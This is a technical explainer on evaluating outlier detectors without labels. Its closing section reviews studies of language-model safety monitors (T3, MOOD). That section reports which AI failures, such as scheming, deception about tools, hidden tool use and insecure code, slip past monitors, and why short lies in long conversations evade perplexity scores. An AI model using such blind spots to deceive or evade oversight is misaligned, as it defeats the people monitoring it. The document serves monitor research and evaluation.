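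$$\text{alarm precision} = \frac{\pi d}{q} = 1 - \frac{(1-\pi) f}{q} \ge 1 - \frac{f}{q}.$$

The last step counts false alarms as if every input were in-class, so it never underestimates their number. The result is therefore a lower bound on precision, and unlike the earlier upper bound, it doesn't require the base rate.

In the earlier example of 100,000 inputs, both detectors had a false-alarm rate of 1%, so each should raise at most about 1,000 false alarms. The better one raised 1,890 alarms, so its precision was at least 47.1% (the true figure was 47.6%). The other raised 1,040, so its precision was at least 3.8% (the true figure was 4.8%).

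The calculation assumes a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, but a threshold set on a finite calibration set gives a rate somewhat above or below its target. The number of false alarms also varies by chance between batches of inputs. The table allows for both kinds of variation, with 95% confidence, for a threshold fixed in advance.

| Calibration examples | Most false alarms to expect | Floor with 1,890 alarms | Floor with 1,040 alarms |
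|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 1,570 | 17% | 0% |
| 9,999 | 1,180 | 38% | 0% |
| 99,999 | 1,070 | 43% | 0% |

For the weaker detector, 40 more alarms than expected could easily be due to chance, even with 100,000 calibration examples. The floor is most useful when the number of real alarms is large compared with the uncertainty in the number of false alarms.

Drift is a more serious problem because more data don't fix it. If a new microphone increased the false-alarm rate on healthy clips to 1.9%, the detector would raise about 1,900 alarms even if no machines were broken. The formula would still give a precision floor of 47%.

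### Why the detection rate stays unknown

Rearranging the equation for $q$ gives the detection rate as $d = f + (q-f)/\pi$, which depends heavily on the base rate $\pi$. All the rows below are consistent with a detector that flags 1.89% of inputs and has a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Base rate | Detection rate | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 99.9% | 47.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 47.6% |
| 2% | 45.5% | 48.1% |
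| 5% | 18.8% | 49.7% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 52.4% |

Precision hardly changes, while the detection rate falls from nearly all outliers to a tenth of them. The number of alarms rules out base rates below 0.9%, because at a lower rate even a detector that caught every outlier would raise fewer alarms than were observed. It sets no useful upper limit, because outliers that score like in-class inputs don't change the number of alarms.

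Some estimators of the base rate need only in-class examples and unlabelled inputs. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) compares several on twelve datasets. But any such method must assume that some outliers can be told apart from the class. If a faulty machine sounded exactly like a healthy one, the data would look the same however common the fault was.

Someone can also check a random sample of alarms by hand. If 48 of 100 turn out to be real, precision is probably between 38% and 58%, whatever the base rate and even after drift. Estimating the detection rate this way takes much more checking. In the example, the better detector accepted 98,110 inputs, of which 100 were outliers, so finding one would mean checking nearly a thousand accepted inputs on average.

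### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The floor gives the precision at one threshold. A builder may prefer to choose the precision and let the data determine the threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of inputs, using the conformal p-values from the earlier section on thresholds. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, where a batch with no alarms counts as zero. For a batch of $m$ inputs and a target rate $\beta$, the steps are:

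1. Compute the p-value of every input and sort them from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le k\beta/m$.
3. Flag the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no $k$ qualifies.

This procedure applies the precision floor to every possible threshold. Flagging every input with a p-value of at most $t$ gives a false-alarm rate of about $t$. If that flags $k$ of the $m$ inputs, then $q = k/m$ and the floor is $1 - tm/k$. The procedure uses the largest $t$ for which the floor is at least $1-\beta$.

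Suppose a batch has ten clips, the calibration set has 999, and the target is 10%.

| Rank $k$ | p-value | Limit $k\beta/m$ | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.05 | No |
| 6 to 10 | 0.240 and above | 0.06 to 0.10 | No |

The largest qualifying rank is 4, so the procedure flags four clips, including the one at rank 3, which did not meet its own limit. A plain threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate would also flag the fifth clip.

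The p-values in a batch are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain few high scores, every p-value in the batch is too small. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below $(1-\pi)\beta$, where $\pi$ is the share of outliers in the batch. Other methods are less robust, such as Fisher's test, which combines p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers. At its usual setting, Fisher's test should give a false alarm 5% of the time, but with three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, the rate approaches 20.5% as both numbers grow.

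Detecting rare outliers requires a large calibration set. To flag a single outlier among 1,000 inputs at a 10% false discovery rate, its p-value must be at most 0.0001. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so this requires at least 9,999 calibration examples, and the outlier must score above all of them. If the batch has ten obvious outliers, the limit for the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.001, and 999 examples are enough.

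Bates and colleagues tested the procedure on seven datasets with an isolation forest and a target of 20%. Outliers made up 10% of each test set.

| Dataset | False discovery rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 98.1% |
| KDDCup99 (network intrusions) | 19.4% | 75.4% |
| Credit card fraud | 19.1% | 67.9% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 41.7% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 17.6% |
| Cover | 9.9% | 1.2% |
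| ALOI | 2.5% | 0% |

The procedure kept the false discovery rate near or below the target on every dataset, but the detection rate ranged from 98% to zero. A builder with no labels would notice that the detector raised almost no alarms on the last two datasets, but couldn't tell whether outliers were absent or the detector was poor.

These tests used a refinement by Storey that estimates the in-class share of the batch from the large p-values. In-class p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half should exceed 0.5. If 460 of 1,000 p-values do, the method adds one to that count and divides by 500, which gives an estimate of 92% in-class. The procedure can then run at a target of $\beta/0.92$ and flag slightly more inputs. If ten of those 460 inputs were outliers that the detector missed, only 450 were in-class, and the true in-class share would be 90%. The estimate is too high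 because it counts missed outliers as in-class, so it can't be used to measure how many the detector misses.

The procedure also can't be run until the whole batch is available. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that there are versions for inputs arriving one at a time, but that these are more conservative because each decision has to be made without the later p-values.

### Bounds on the realised share of false alarms

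A false discovery rate is an average over many calibration sets and batches. In the experiments on digits, the average was 20.2%, but the worst tenth of the calibration sets gave rates of 26.6% or more. The stricter p-values that Bates and colleagues designed for this problem reduced the 26.6% to 17.3%, but also cut the detection rate from 41.7% to 9.6%.

Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, instead bound the share of alarms in the current batch that are false, which is one minus the batch's alarm precision. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, the bound holds at every threshold simultaneously, so it still applies when people choose a threshold after seeing the results, as they often do. For example, an analyst who finds too few alarms at a 5% target may try 10% and then 15%, which the usual guarantee doesn't cover.

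The bound relies on the fact that, for in-class inputs, the joint distribution of conformal p-values depends only on the number of calibration and test examples. Song and colleagues can therefore simulate it without knowing anything about the data or the detector. They simulate many batches and find a curve $G(t)$ such that, in 90% of the batches, the share of p-values up to $t$ stays below $G(t)$ at every $t$. With 90% confidence, a real batch of $m$ inputs then has at most $m\,G(t)$ false alarms at threshold $t$, and dividing by the number of alarms gives the bound.

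Two refinements tighten the bound on false alarms. First, loosening the threshold can't add more false alarms than total alarms, so a good bound at a strict threshold also limits the false alarms at looser ones. Second, the p-values give an upper limit on the number of in-class inputs in the batch, which replaces $m$ in the calculation.

Song and colleagues tested the bound on simulated data with 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 test inputs, a tenth of them outliers. It held at all thresholds in 96 of 100 runs, against a target of 90. In an experiment on selecting drug candidates, an analyst kept raising the target share of false discoveries until at least 5% of candidates qualified. The final target understated the real share, while the new bound stayed above it. Because the bound covers every threshold, it can be loose at any particular one, and it still assumes that in-class data haven't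 drifted.

### Total error from a known base rate

With unlabelled inputs, the error formula that Menahem and colleagues use becomes a real estimate. Its derivation takes two steps. Accepted inputs consist of in-class inputs and missed outliers, so if $A = 1-q$ is the share of inputs accepted, the missed outliers make up

$$\pi(1-d) = A - (1-\pi)(1-f).$$

Adding the false alarms, $(1-\pi)f$, gives

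$$\text{total error} = A - (1-\pi) + 2f(1-\pi),$$

and accuracy is one minus this. If $A$ comes from cross-validation on in-class data, as Menahem and colleagues suggest, the formula can't distinguish the two example detectors. At a base rate of 1%, it puts the error of both at 1.98%. With $A$ measured on the unlabelled inputs, it gives 1.09% for the better detector and 1.94% for the other, which are their true errors.

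The estimate is only as accurate as the assumed base rate. If the builder assumes 2% when the true rate is 1%, the better detector's estimated error rises from 1.09% to 2.07%. Comparing two detectors with the same false-alarm rate is safer, because the base rate cancels from the difference between their errors, leaving only the difference in how many inputs they accept.

### A substitute for F1

Lee and Liu, in *Learning with Positive and Unlabeled Examples Using Weighted Logistic Regression*, propose a criterion that doesn't need the base rate at all. They treat in-class data as positive. Let $r = 1-f$ be the share of in-class inputs accepted, and $p$ the share of accepted inputs that are in-class. The share of all inputs that are both in-class and accepted is $r(1-\pi)$ and also $pA$. Setting these equal and multiplying by $r$ gives

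$$\frac{p\,r}{1-\pi} = \frac{r^2}{A}.$$

We can estimate $r$ from in-class data and $A$ from unlabelled inputs. The left-hand side is the product of precision and recall divided by a constant. Like F1, it is large only when both precision and recall are large.

Lee and Liu tested this on messages from 20 online discussion groups, treating each group in turn as the class. They used the criterion to choose one of four settings for a classifier trained on labelled in-class messages and unlabelled messages. When 70% of the in-class training messages were unlabelled, the chosen settings gave an average F1 of 0.659, compared with 0.675 for the best setting and 0.619 for a criterion that adds the two observed error rates.

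About a twentieth of the messages were in-class. Such a low share is typical in searches for a few relevant documents, but in outlier detection nearly everything is in-class. The better detector in the example then scores $0.99^2/0.9811 = 0.999$, while one that accepts everything scores exactly 1 and so ranks higher.

Swapping the classes fixes this. The product of alarm precision and detection rate is then $\pi d^2/q$. When outliers are rare, $\pi d$ is close to $q-f$, so the product is roughly $(q-f)^2/q$ times an unknown constant that is the same for every detector. The better detector now scores 0.0042 and the weaker one 0.000015. A detector that raises almost no alarms scores close to zero.

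### Ranking detectors in particle physics

Physicists who search for unknown particles have the same problem, since nobody can label a collision that produced one. Hein, Kasieczka and colleagues (2025), in *How to pick the best anomaly detector?*, rank detectors by a measure they call ARGOS. It compares the share of unlabelled collisions flagged, $q$, with the share flagged in a sample that contains only known physics, $f$:

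$$\text{ARGOS} = \frac{q}{\sqrt{f}} - \sqrt{f} = \frac{q-f}{\sqrt f} = \frac{\pi\,(d-f)}{\sqrt f}.$$

The square root appears because random variation in the number of false alarms grows with the square root of that number. ARGOS therefore measures the number of extra alarms relative to this noise. At a fixed false-alarm rate, it always ranks detectors by detection rate, because $\pi$ is the same for all of them. In the two-factory example, the scores are 0.089 and 0.004, so the builder would pick the right detector in either factory without any labels, if the live clips contained enough faults.

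The detectors that Hein and colleagues compared also learn from the unlabelled data. They are classifiers trained to separate the background sample from the live collisions. *Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018) describes the underlying result, by Blanchard and colleagues, that in-class data plus an unlabelled mixture turn outlier detection into ordinary classification. The density of live inputs relative to in-class ones is

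$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,p_\text{in}(x) + \pi\,p_\text{out}(x)}{p_\text{in}(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{p_\text{out}(x)}{p_\text{in}(x)},$$

which rises with $p_\text{out}/p_\text{in}$, the best possible score for telling outliers from the class. If squeals are more common in live clips than in healthy recordings, such a classifier learns to flag squeals.

In practice the outliers may be too few to learn from. Hein and colleagues added a few hundred signal collisions to simulated data with about 120,000 ordinary ones in the range of interest. Researchers usually choose between training stages by validation loss, an average dominated by ordinary collisions. With one method, the best value of $d/\sqrt f$ fell below 10 at 900 signal collisions when they chose by this loss, but stayed above 10 down to about 600 when they chose by ARGOS. ARGOS also did better than the loss in choosing among 100 random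 combinations of settings, and for neural networks it came close to a choice made with the true labels.

However, the background sample has to match the ordinary collisions in the live data, because a detector can get a high score by flagging differences between the two. Hein and colleagues warn that choosing input features by ARGOS would favour those that the background sample reproduces badly. A factory would have the same problem if it recorded its healthy clips with an old microphone and its live clips with a new one, since a detector might score well just by telling the microphones apart.

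### Random photographs as outliers

Some builders have a collection of inputs that certainly don't belong to the class. For photographs, millions are available online. Training a detector to reject such a collection is called outlier exposure. Earlier work used tens of thousands of images, but Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues found in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) that far fewer can be enough.

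They took one class of photograph, such as airplanes, as in-class data and tested on the other classes. The random images used in training included none from the test classes. They trained an ordinary two-class classifier and a "hypersphere" classifier, a variant of Deep SVDD that also pushes the random images away from the centre. On 30 classes from ImageNet, the ordinary classifier reached an AUROC of 97.7% with all the random images, compared with 91.6% for the best earlier method that used none. About 256 random images were enough to beat the earlier methods.

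With a single well-chosen image, the hypersphere classifier still reached 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes. But Liznerski and colleagues chose that image by trying many candidates and keeping those with the highest AUROC on the test outliers, a search that someone without outliers can't run. The worst single images gave 39.2% for the hypersphere classifier and 26.3% for the ordinary one, both well below chance. One ideal image helped the hypersphere classifier about as much as 32 random ones, so collecting a few dozen random images is more practical.

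Random photographs probably work here because the test outliers are also photographs of everyday things. In the framework of Steinwart and colleagues, they are a much better guess at the reference distribution than random pixels. The benefit shrinks when the guess is poor:

- On the industrial products of MVTec-AD, the hypersphere classifier reached only about 70% and the ordinary one 66%, while the best methods reach about 99%. Adding more random photographs made little difference.
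- On textures, both methods reached about 73%, again with little benefit from more images.
- When the in-class data combined many classes and the outliers came from just one, the detectors needed many more random images to do well.

The hypersphere classifier did better than an ordinary classifier when the random images were uninformative or very few (fewer than 8 on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet). It still learns a compact region around the class, so it depends less on which outliers are in its training set.

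### When known outliers mislead

Real outliers are usually all of a few kinds, so they are not necessarily a better choice than random photographs. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) compared detectors trained only on normal data (Deep SVDD and autoencoders) with four extensions that also learned from labelled anomalies. They used pictures of clothing, satellite data and recordings of radio misuse. Training on labelled anomalies improved detection of some other kinds of anomaly and worsened detection of others.

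Their measure is the difference between two detectors' detection rates at the same false-alarm rate. For example, if scores are normally distributed as in the earlier table of detection rates, a one-class detector that gives rumbling bearings a mean score of 3 detects 75% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. Training it on recordings of squealing bearings might make it rely more on high-pitched sound, lowering the mean score for rumbles to 1.5. The detection rate for rumbles would then drop to 20%, a loss of 55 percentage points, even though the false-alarm rate would still be 1% and a test on squeals would show an improvement.

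*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) reports an experiment on coloured handwritten digits in which red digits and ones of any colour were normal. A classifier trained with outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 98%, while one trained on real anomalies of only some of the kinds in the test reached 75%. The real anomalies were worse training data because they covered less of the range of possible anomalies. One remedy is to mix uniform points with the known outliers, as Lau and colleagues did.

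A builder with several kinds of known fault can check for this bias by leaving each kind out of training in turn and testing the detector on it. If the detector does worse on the omitted kind than a plain one-class model, training on the other labelled faults is hurting its ability to detect unfamiliar kinds.

A test on only a few outliers gives an imprecise estimate of the detection rate. A detector that catches three out of three recorded faults could still have a detection rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. One that catches 18 out of 20 could have a rate anywhere from 68% to 99%. Ye and colleagues derive how many examples are needed to compare two detectors reliably. The number is proportional to the inverse square of the allowed error, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. Their result assumes that the test outliers are a fair sample of all the outliers the detector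 will meet, which is rarely true of a handful of old fault recordings.

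## Language-model monitors fitted to safe text

A language-model monitor reads the prompts that people send to a model, or whole conversations, and flags the dangerous ones. Most monitors are two-class classifiers trained on both safe and harmful text, and they can miss harm that takes an unfamiliar form. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 100 harmful requests to LlamaGuard, a widely used monitor. It flagged 72 when the requests were in plain language, but only 12 to 50 when they were disguised, depending on which of three disguises was used.

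Detecting attacks on language models seems well suited to a one-class model, because safe text is plentiful and developers can't collect examples of future attacks. Two studies from 2026 tried this approach. One fits a detector to safe prompts alone, and the other adds detectors of unusual text to an ordinary safety classifier.

### Trust The Typical

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, argue that safe prompts fill a compact region of the space of meanings, and that harmful prompts have to leave it. Their detector, T3, scores a prompt in three steps:

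1. Three text encoders each turn the prompt into a point. An encoder is a network that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. For each encoder, T3 compares the point with its neighbours and computes four features, which makes twelve in total.
3. A Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM, fitted to the features of safe prompts, turns the twelve numbers into an anomaly score.

T3 uses about 40,000 safe prompts as reference points, drawn from public collections of instructions for chatbots, such as Alpaca and Dolly. Around each reference prompt it places a ball that reaches to the $k$-th nearest other reference prompt, and around each tested prompt a ball that reaches to the $k$-th nearest other tested prompt.

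| Feature | What it records |
|---|---|
| Precision | Whether the tested prompt lies in the ball of any reference prompt |
| Density | How many reference prompts' balls contain it |
| Recall | What share of the reference prompts lie in its own ball |
| Coverage | Whether its own ball contains any reference prompt |

"Precision" and "recall" here have nothing to do with alarm precision or the detection rate.

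Ganguly and colleagues summarise each test by its FPR@95, which they define as the share of safe prompts the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful ones. Lower scores are better. The table gives some of their results.

| Harmful text | Gaussian mixture | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive social-media posts) | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 20.8% | 17.2% |
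| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 15.8% | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| XSTest (harmful requests that resemble harmless ones) | 81.4% | 87.6% |

A monitor set to catch 95% of the harmful prompts in XSTest would also flag more than 80% of all safe prompts. AUROC also varies across datasets, from 0.99 on OffensEval to between 0.58 and 0.68 on XSTest.

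### Which rate the threshold fixes

A builder who has only safe text can't set a threshold for 95% detection, because finding that threshold requires a sample of harmful prompts. The threshold also depends on which harmful prompts are in the sample. The table shows this for normally distributed scores, as in the earlier table of detection rates, with safe prompts averaging 0.

| Mean score of harmful prompts | False alarms at 95% detection | Detection at 1% false alarms |
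|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9% | 95% |
| 1 | 74% | 9% |

The middle column needs a different threshold in each row, while the right-hand column uses a single threshold for both rows, and the builder can set that threshold from safe prompts alone.

The FPR@95 values that Ganguly and colleagues report don't seem to match their definition. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, they test on 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones and report an FPR@95 of 22.17% for the Gaussian mixture. That is 133 out of 600, but no whole number out of 1,500 gives it. Another experiment has 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, and the reported 4.35% is 2 out of 46 but can't be a share of 250. Several of the weaker methods on OR-Bench also have an F1 of exactly 0.8333, which a detector gets by accepting everything if safe text is the positive class.

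So the software probably treated safe text as the positive class, which would make a "false positive" a harmful prompt that the detector accepted. If so, the threshold accepts 95% of safe prompts in every test, and the table above gives the share of outliers accepted at a 5% false-alarm rate. T3 would then have missed 2.0% of the offensive posts in OffensEval and 81 to 88% of the harmful prompts in XSTest.

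Under this reading, the method has the advantage that a builder with only safe text can set a 5% false-alarm rate. But the reading weakens the claim that T3 greatly reduces over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. If every method flags 5% of the safe prompts by design, the OR-Bench figures measure missed toxic prompts rather than over-refusal. The detector in that experiment had also trained on 3,500 of the benchmark's own safe prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how often a detector fitted to ordinary instructions would flag them.

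A false-alarm rate set on tidy public data may not hold for real users either. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK, an attack detector that reads a language model's internal activations. They set its thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, one of T3's sources. On harmless prompts from real users, the false-alarm rate was 12% to 27%, depending on the language model. Chance can't explain the difference, because calibrating on 200 prompts gives a standard deviation of only about 1.5 percentage points. MTK also uses harmful examples, but its threshold depends only on safe prompts, so T3's threshold would be exposed to the same kind of drift.

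### How T3's settings were chosen

The one-class SVM needs a value of $\nu$, which limits the share of training points outside its boundary. Ganguly and colleagues tried five values from 0.01 to 0.5 and picked one by "validation accuracy". If the validation set held only safe prompts, the search would tend to pick the loosest boundary. If it also held harmful prompts, they tuned the model on labelled outliers. Their description of the method fits either case, although they state that they used no harmful labels to train the SVM or the mixture.

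The Gaussian mixture has no $\nu$, and Ganguly and colleagues chose its number of components without using harmful text. They used the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a good fit to the safe data and penalises extra components. The mixture did nearly as well as the SVM on OffensEval and slightly better on XSTest, so tuning on outliers is unlikely to be the main reason for T3's best results.

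A more serious concern is that recall and coverage depend on which other prompts are in the test. Suppose the test contains one harmful prompt and many safe ones. The harmful prompt's ball is just large enough to contain its $k$ nearest tested prompts, all of them safe. The reference prompts come from the same distribution as those $k$ neighbours, so the ball contains them at the same rate as a safe prompt's ball would, however far away the harmful prompt is. Its recall and coverage then have the same distribution as a safe prompt's, so neither feature can be used to detect it.

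When hundreds of harmful prompts come from one collection, each has close neighbours that are also harmful, so the ball around it stays small and may contain no safe reference prompts. The detector can then recognise a group of similar new prompts, which is easier than recognising a single prompt.

Ganguly and colleagues removed features from T3 to see what each pair contributed. With all four features, FPR@95 was between 0.1% and 1.6% on four benchmarks. With only precision and density, which don't depend on the rest of the batch, it was between 21% and 35%. A live monitor that sees an occasional harmful prompt would probably perform more like the second version. When the researchers ran T3 inside a text-generation server in batches of 32, it added 1.5% to 6% to the running time.

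### Harm or source

In most of these tests, the safe and harmful texts also came from different sources. OffensEval consists of social-media posts, while T3's safe text consists of instructions to a chatbot. A detector could separate the two almost perfectly by distinguishing posts from instructions, but it would then also flag a harmless post about the weather.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows that a text's source can be easy to detect from a language model's internal activations. Fomin trained classifiers on these activations, using 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. One classifier identified the dataset that a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Others separated malicious prompts from benign ones. For one model, the AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation but 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset left out of training. Across four models, the gap was between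 8 and 16.5 points. These were two-class classifiers, so the result doesn't measure how much T3 relies on source, but it is a reason for caution about high scores on mixed collections.

Two tests in the T3 paper drew safe and unsafe text from the same source, and their results differed. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired preferred and rejected chatbot responses, T3 and every other method scored close to chance. This is weak evidence against T3, since the two responses in a pair may differ by a word and the preferred one can be offensive too. Ganguly and colleagues reasonably attribute the scores to the contaminated "safe" class, though an appendix also lists HH-RLHF among the sources of T3's safe training data. On OR-Bench, T3 reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93. This is probably the best sign that T3 can detect something about harm itself, at least after training on safe prompts from the same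 benchmark.

The results on other languages are harder to interpret. The SVM version had an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages, and Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harm leaves the same trace in all of them. But a detector that reacted to the prompts' source or language would score similarly. Testing on harmless prompts in the same languages would help to separate these explanations, and the second study includes such a test.

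### MOOD: false alarms first, detection afterwards

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces the MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark. Existing safety classifiers have already been trained on most known kinds of harm, so they are difficult to test on new ones. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on about 85,000 labelled conversations that leave out seven kinds of failure, and tested them on those seven.

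Each monitor's threshold was set so that the monitor flagged 1%, or about 22, of 2,160 safe conversations of the same type as the training data. The thresholds were set before anyone measured how many conversations each monitor caught in each of the seven sets. Someone deploying a monitor would have to work in the same order.

The basic monitor is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues added two detectors of unusual text. The first is a language model fine-tuned only on the safe conversations. It scores a conversation by its perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts each successive word. The second computes the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's activations on a conversation and its activations on safe training conversations. This detector isn't purely one-class, because the guard model learned its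 features from unsafe examples too.

The table gives detection rates at the 1% threshold for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters.

| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (attacks that get round a model's safety training) | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
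| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages include the first row, which isn't an unseen kind of failure. Over the seven unseen kinds alone, the guard model averages 31.3% and the version with both detectors averages 39.2%. Both averages are lower than the published ones, but the gain is 7.9 points instead of 6.9.

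The averages also combine very different detection rates. The monitors caught most of the conversations in which an assistant tries to control the user, but almost none of those with insecure code or deception about tools. Feng and colleagues partly explain this difference by looking at the perplexity of individual words. Extremely flattering responses contain surprising words throughout, which raises their average perplexity. A lie about a failed tool may take up only one sentence in a long and otherwise ordinary conversation, so it has little effect on the average.

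The benefit of the added detectors also depends on the threshold. At a 0.5% false-alarm rate, adding both raised the average, calculated the published way, from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, it rose from 44.1% to 50.2%.

### What the MOOD monitors learned from unsafe text

The guard model's score and the two detectors' scores are on different scales, so Feng and colleagues combine them in a weighted sum:

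$$S_\text{combined}(x) = S_\text{guard}(x) + \lambda\, S_\text{unusual}(x).$$

The chosen weight $\lambda$ is the largest that doesn't lower the detection rate on the 784 familiar unsafe conversations, with the threshold still at 1% false alarms. This choice requires labelled harmful text, so a builder with only safe conversations couldn't make it, but most builders of monitors do have some examples of known harm. The procedure doesn't use the seven unseen kinds, so it is much fairer than tuning on the same outliers that appear in the test.

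Feng and colleagues describe the aim as flagging a conversation if it looks either unsafe or unfamiliar, but in a weighted sum, a strong "safe" score from the guard model can outweigh a high score for unfamiliarity. This may be one reason insecure code gets through. A monitor could instead raise an alarm when either score passes its own threshold, but the combined false alarms would have to stay within the 1% limit.

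One other choice did draw on the unseen failures. Feng and colleagues compared six ways of computing the Mahalanobis distance, which differed in whether the activations came from the original model or the guard model and in how they were combined across words. They kept the best one, which had a published average of 44.8%. The other five averaged between 39.3% and 40.6%, barely above the guard model's 38.8%. A builder without those test sets might have picked any of the six.

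The chosen version also raised the average on the five other base models, by 2.6 to 7.6 points, so the improvement is not limited to one model. However, all of these comparisons use the same seven kinds of failure.

A monitor described as an out-of-distribution detector can also rely on known attacks more directly. AdaptiveGuard, which Yang and colleagues built, flags prompts by Mahalanobis distance and catches 95.5% of the unfamiliar attacks in their test. But during training it also learns to separate a set of known attack prompts from ordinary ones, so it is an example of outlier exposure, and its result is little evidence of what a detector can achieve with safe text alone.

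### Unusual but harmless

Feng and colleagues also tested their monitors on 500 harmless conversations. They made these by machine-translating safe conversations of the familiar type into Swahili, so that only the language changed.

| Monitor | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| With both | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

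Every monitor's threshold allowed 1% false alarms on familiar safe text. The monitor using the Mahalanobis detector flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili but only 1.8% of the conversations with insecure code. It measured distance from the training data, and a change of language increased that distance much more than a security hole did.

Unfamiliar conversations can roughly double a monitor's false alarms even when they make up only 1% of traffic. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful and 10,000 are harmless but in a language missing from the training data. If the monitor with both detectors performed as it did in these tests, it would catch about 39 of the harmful conversations, but it would also raise about 9,900 false alarms on familiar conversations and 9,780 on unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar conversations would reduce the share of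 alarms that are correct from 0.4% to 0.2%.

Feng and colleagues reply that developers can check harmless anomalies and add them to the training data, after which they are no longer anomalies. They also think it may be worth accepting extra false alarms to catch a catastrophic failure. Their experiment supports the first point. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis distance cut the false-alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the average detection rate stayed at 44.8%.

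So few examples can have such an effect because the Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance of the training data. If $m$ new examples join $n$ old ones at a point $D$ standard deviations away in some direction, the squared distance of that point in that direction falls from $D^2$ to

$$\frac{n D^2}{n + m + m D^2},$$

which can never exceed $n/m$. With 40,000 old examples, 20 new ones and $D = 100$, it drops from 10,000 to about 1,670.

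But the formula ignores whether a conversation is harmful, so a harmful Swahili conversation at the same point would get the same reduction. The monitor would then depend on the guard model to catch it, and the guard model learned what harm looks like mainly from English. The Swahili test contains only harmless conversations, so it can't measure how much this repair reduces detection of harmful conversations in Swahili.

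Each kind of novelty also needs its own repair. Someone must notice the surge of alarms, read enough of the conversations to confirm that they are harmless, and add examples. This is manageable for a language, which is easy to name and produces many similar alarms, but it would be harder for a thousand rare topics that each produce a few alarms a month.

### Harmful but ordinary

Adding harmless training examples can't help a detector catch harm that looks ordinary, as in XSTest or the conversations about failed tools, and may even make such harm look more typical. Ganguly and colleagues accept this limit and suggest using T3 as a quick first screen, followed by a model that reasons about the intent behind borderline prompts.

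Training on examples of other failures can improve detection more than adding a measure of unfamiliarity. Feng and colleagues trained the Gemma guard model on six of the seven kinds of failure, tested it on the seventh, and repeated this for each kind. The average detection rate was 52%, compared with 39% for the original guard model plus both detectors. Some of this improvement comes from similarities between the test sets, since two of them involve deception about tools. The improvement was also uneven, with detection of scheming rising from 37% to 82% but detection of insecure code rising only from zero to 2%.
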